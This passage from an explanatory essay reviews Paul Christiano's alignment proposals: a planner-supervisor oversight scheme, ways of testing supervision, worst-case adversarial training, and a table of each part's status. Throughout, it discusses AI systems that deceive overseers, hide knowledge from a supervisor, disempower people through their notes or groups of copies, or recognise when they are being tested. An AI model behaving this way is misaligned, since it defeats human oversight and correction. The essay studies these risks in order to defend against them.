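Christiano outlined a system with a planning AI and a supervisor AI. The planner proposes actions and earns rewards according to how people, with AI help, evaluate the likely consequences. The supervisor helps with those evaluations and earns rewards for answers that people, also with AI help, judge accurate. Both are part of the same network, so training shapes its internal workings for both jobs. Both also receive the same data from the environment, so if the planner uses a calculator, the supervisor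 gets the result too. People train the planner on a random sample of its decisions.

This arrangement resembles Christiano's earlier suggestion that an agent share weights with a second agent that explains its decisions. It should make informed oversight easier, because the supervisor starts with whatever the shared network has learned, but the supervisor may not use all of it. For example, the planner might implicitly represent the fact that a new configuration silences an alarm, while the supervisor answers questions about that configuration without using this information. He said his work focused on such cases.

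He named two main ways for the system to fail. The evaluations might not be good enough, which supervisors are meant to prevent, or the planner might be deceptive. Better evaluations do not prevent deception, so the system still needs something like worst-case training.

Alfour worried instead that, even if the planner and supervisor worked, the planner might build or join a larger, unaligned system of many models and their tools. Christiano replied that the supervisor would evaluate the planner's actions, including their effects on alignment. If the problem was always that one AI would build another that was hard to align, he said, the difficulty had to appear at some step, and he wanted to know where the supervisor's evaluation would first go wrong.

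The two agreed on part of this. A model that can write notes, even with the equivalent of pencil and paper, may do kinds of reasoning that do not happen inside the model itself. In principle, the model and its notes together could deliberately work to disempower people even if nothing inside the model represented that aim. Christiano broadly accepted that training from human feedback, adversarial training and interpretability would not help much with this kind of risk. The risk is similar to a problem in security amplification, where well-behaved copies can form a badly behaved group, so that problem remained after people had stopped using the term "security amplification".

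### Testing supervision before it is needed

Nobody can yet check answers that no human can evaluate, so Christiano suggested to Filan that researchers recreate the situation by choosing supervisors who lack some knowledge or ability that other people have. Laypeople could train an AI to answer questions from a specialist field, and experts could then mark the answers. Blind people could train a model to describe photographs, and sighted people could check the descriptions.

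The debate experiments with physics questions and the 2026 comparison of debate with consultancy follow this pattern. Experiments like these measure how much an overseer's assistants help her. They are less informative about an agent that knows something no expert knows, because nobody has the correct answers to compare against.

Theoretical work on debate also continued with the prover-estimator protocol. It addresses informed oversight but not systematic mistakes by the human judge, which security amplification was supposed to reduce.

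Another part, dividing a task among copies of a model, has returned in work on language models that call themselves. This work doesn't include the distillation step or any test of alignment.

### What remains of worst-case training

Christiano still called adversarial training the most basic thing he was excited about for preventing catastrophic failures. The overseer would examine the agent's proposed actions without carrying them out. If the agent answers a simulated advertisement for someone to run a robot rebellion, the overseer can penalise it before a real one appears.

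Christiano still wanted to let the adversary change the agent's internal state, but he told Filan that the overseer may then be unable to interpret the result. She can compare the agent's action with a web page that the adversary supplies, but if the adversary changes some of the agent's neurons, she may not know what situation the new state represents. She needs to know the situation because almost any action would be right in some state of the world. For example, shutting down the power to a tram line looks like sabotage, but it is the right action if someone has fallen onto the track.

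This makes the limit on the adversary a problem for oversight as well as for training. Christiano saw verification as the extreme version of the same method, with a formal rule for how much the adversary may change. He hoped that separating an agent's knowledge from its aims would help with both outer and inner alignment. If a manual of useful facts is smaller than a scheming agent that contains the same facts, training might find the manual more easily. He was very unsure whether this could be done, and thought the solution would quite likely also need adversarial training or verification.

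In the Conjecture discussion, Paul Christiano argued that researchers could test many of these ideas in advance. For example, if a method requires that an agent cannot distinguish an adversary's examples from real use, researchers can measure whether current models can do so. He thought that if deceptive alignment turns out to be a real problem, there is a more than 50% chance that it could be studied in the laboratory beforehand. Alfour doubted that laboratory results would hold once models had access to tools and the internet.

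The 2025 anti-scheming tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research, in which models sometimes recognised a test, show why this measurement matters.

The table shows the status of each part. "Continued" means that later work has the same aim, even if it uses a different name.

| Part | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting questions into pieces | Continued, but Christiano no longer thought it sufficient | His remarks to Filan on knowledge that comes from data; later work on recursive language models |
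| Reliability amplification | No known withdrawal; voting continued as an engineering method | Experiments on the Towers of Hanoi and other tasks, which leave out malign copies |
| Security amplification | Neglected, but not withdrawn | Christiano's note calling the basic approach plausible; a reader's search that found one passing reference in three years |
| Meta-execution | Withdrawn as a sufficient method | Christiano's note on the same essay |
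| Informed oversight | Continued within low-stakes alignment and work on eliciting latent knowledge | Christiano's interview with Filan and his account of planners and supervisors in the Conjecture discussion |
| Ascription universality | No known withdrawal; its aim continued | Work on eliciting latent knowledge |
| Consensus among models | Removed from the list of methods | Christiano's note on his February 2017 essay |
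| Adversarial training, transparency and verification | Continued | Christiano's interview with Filan; later experiments on adversarial training and rare outputs |
| The overall loop of AI-assisted training | Continued as part of scalable oversight | Christiano's list of measures in the Conjecture discussion; continuing research on debate |
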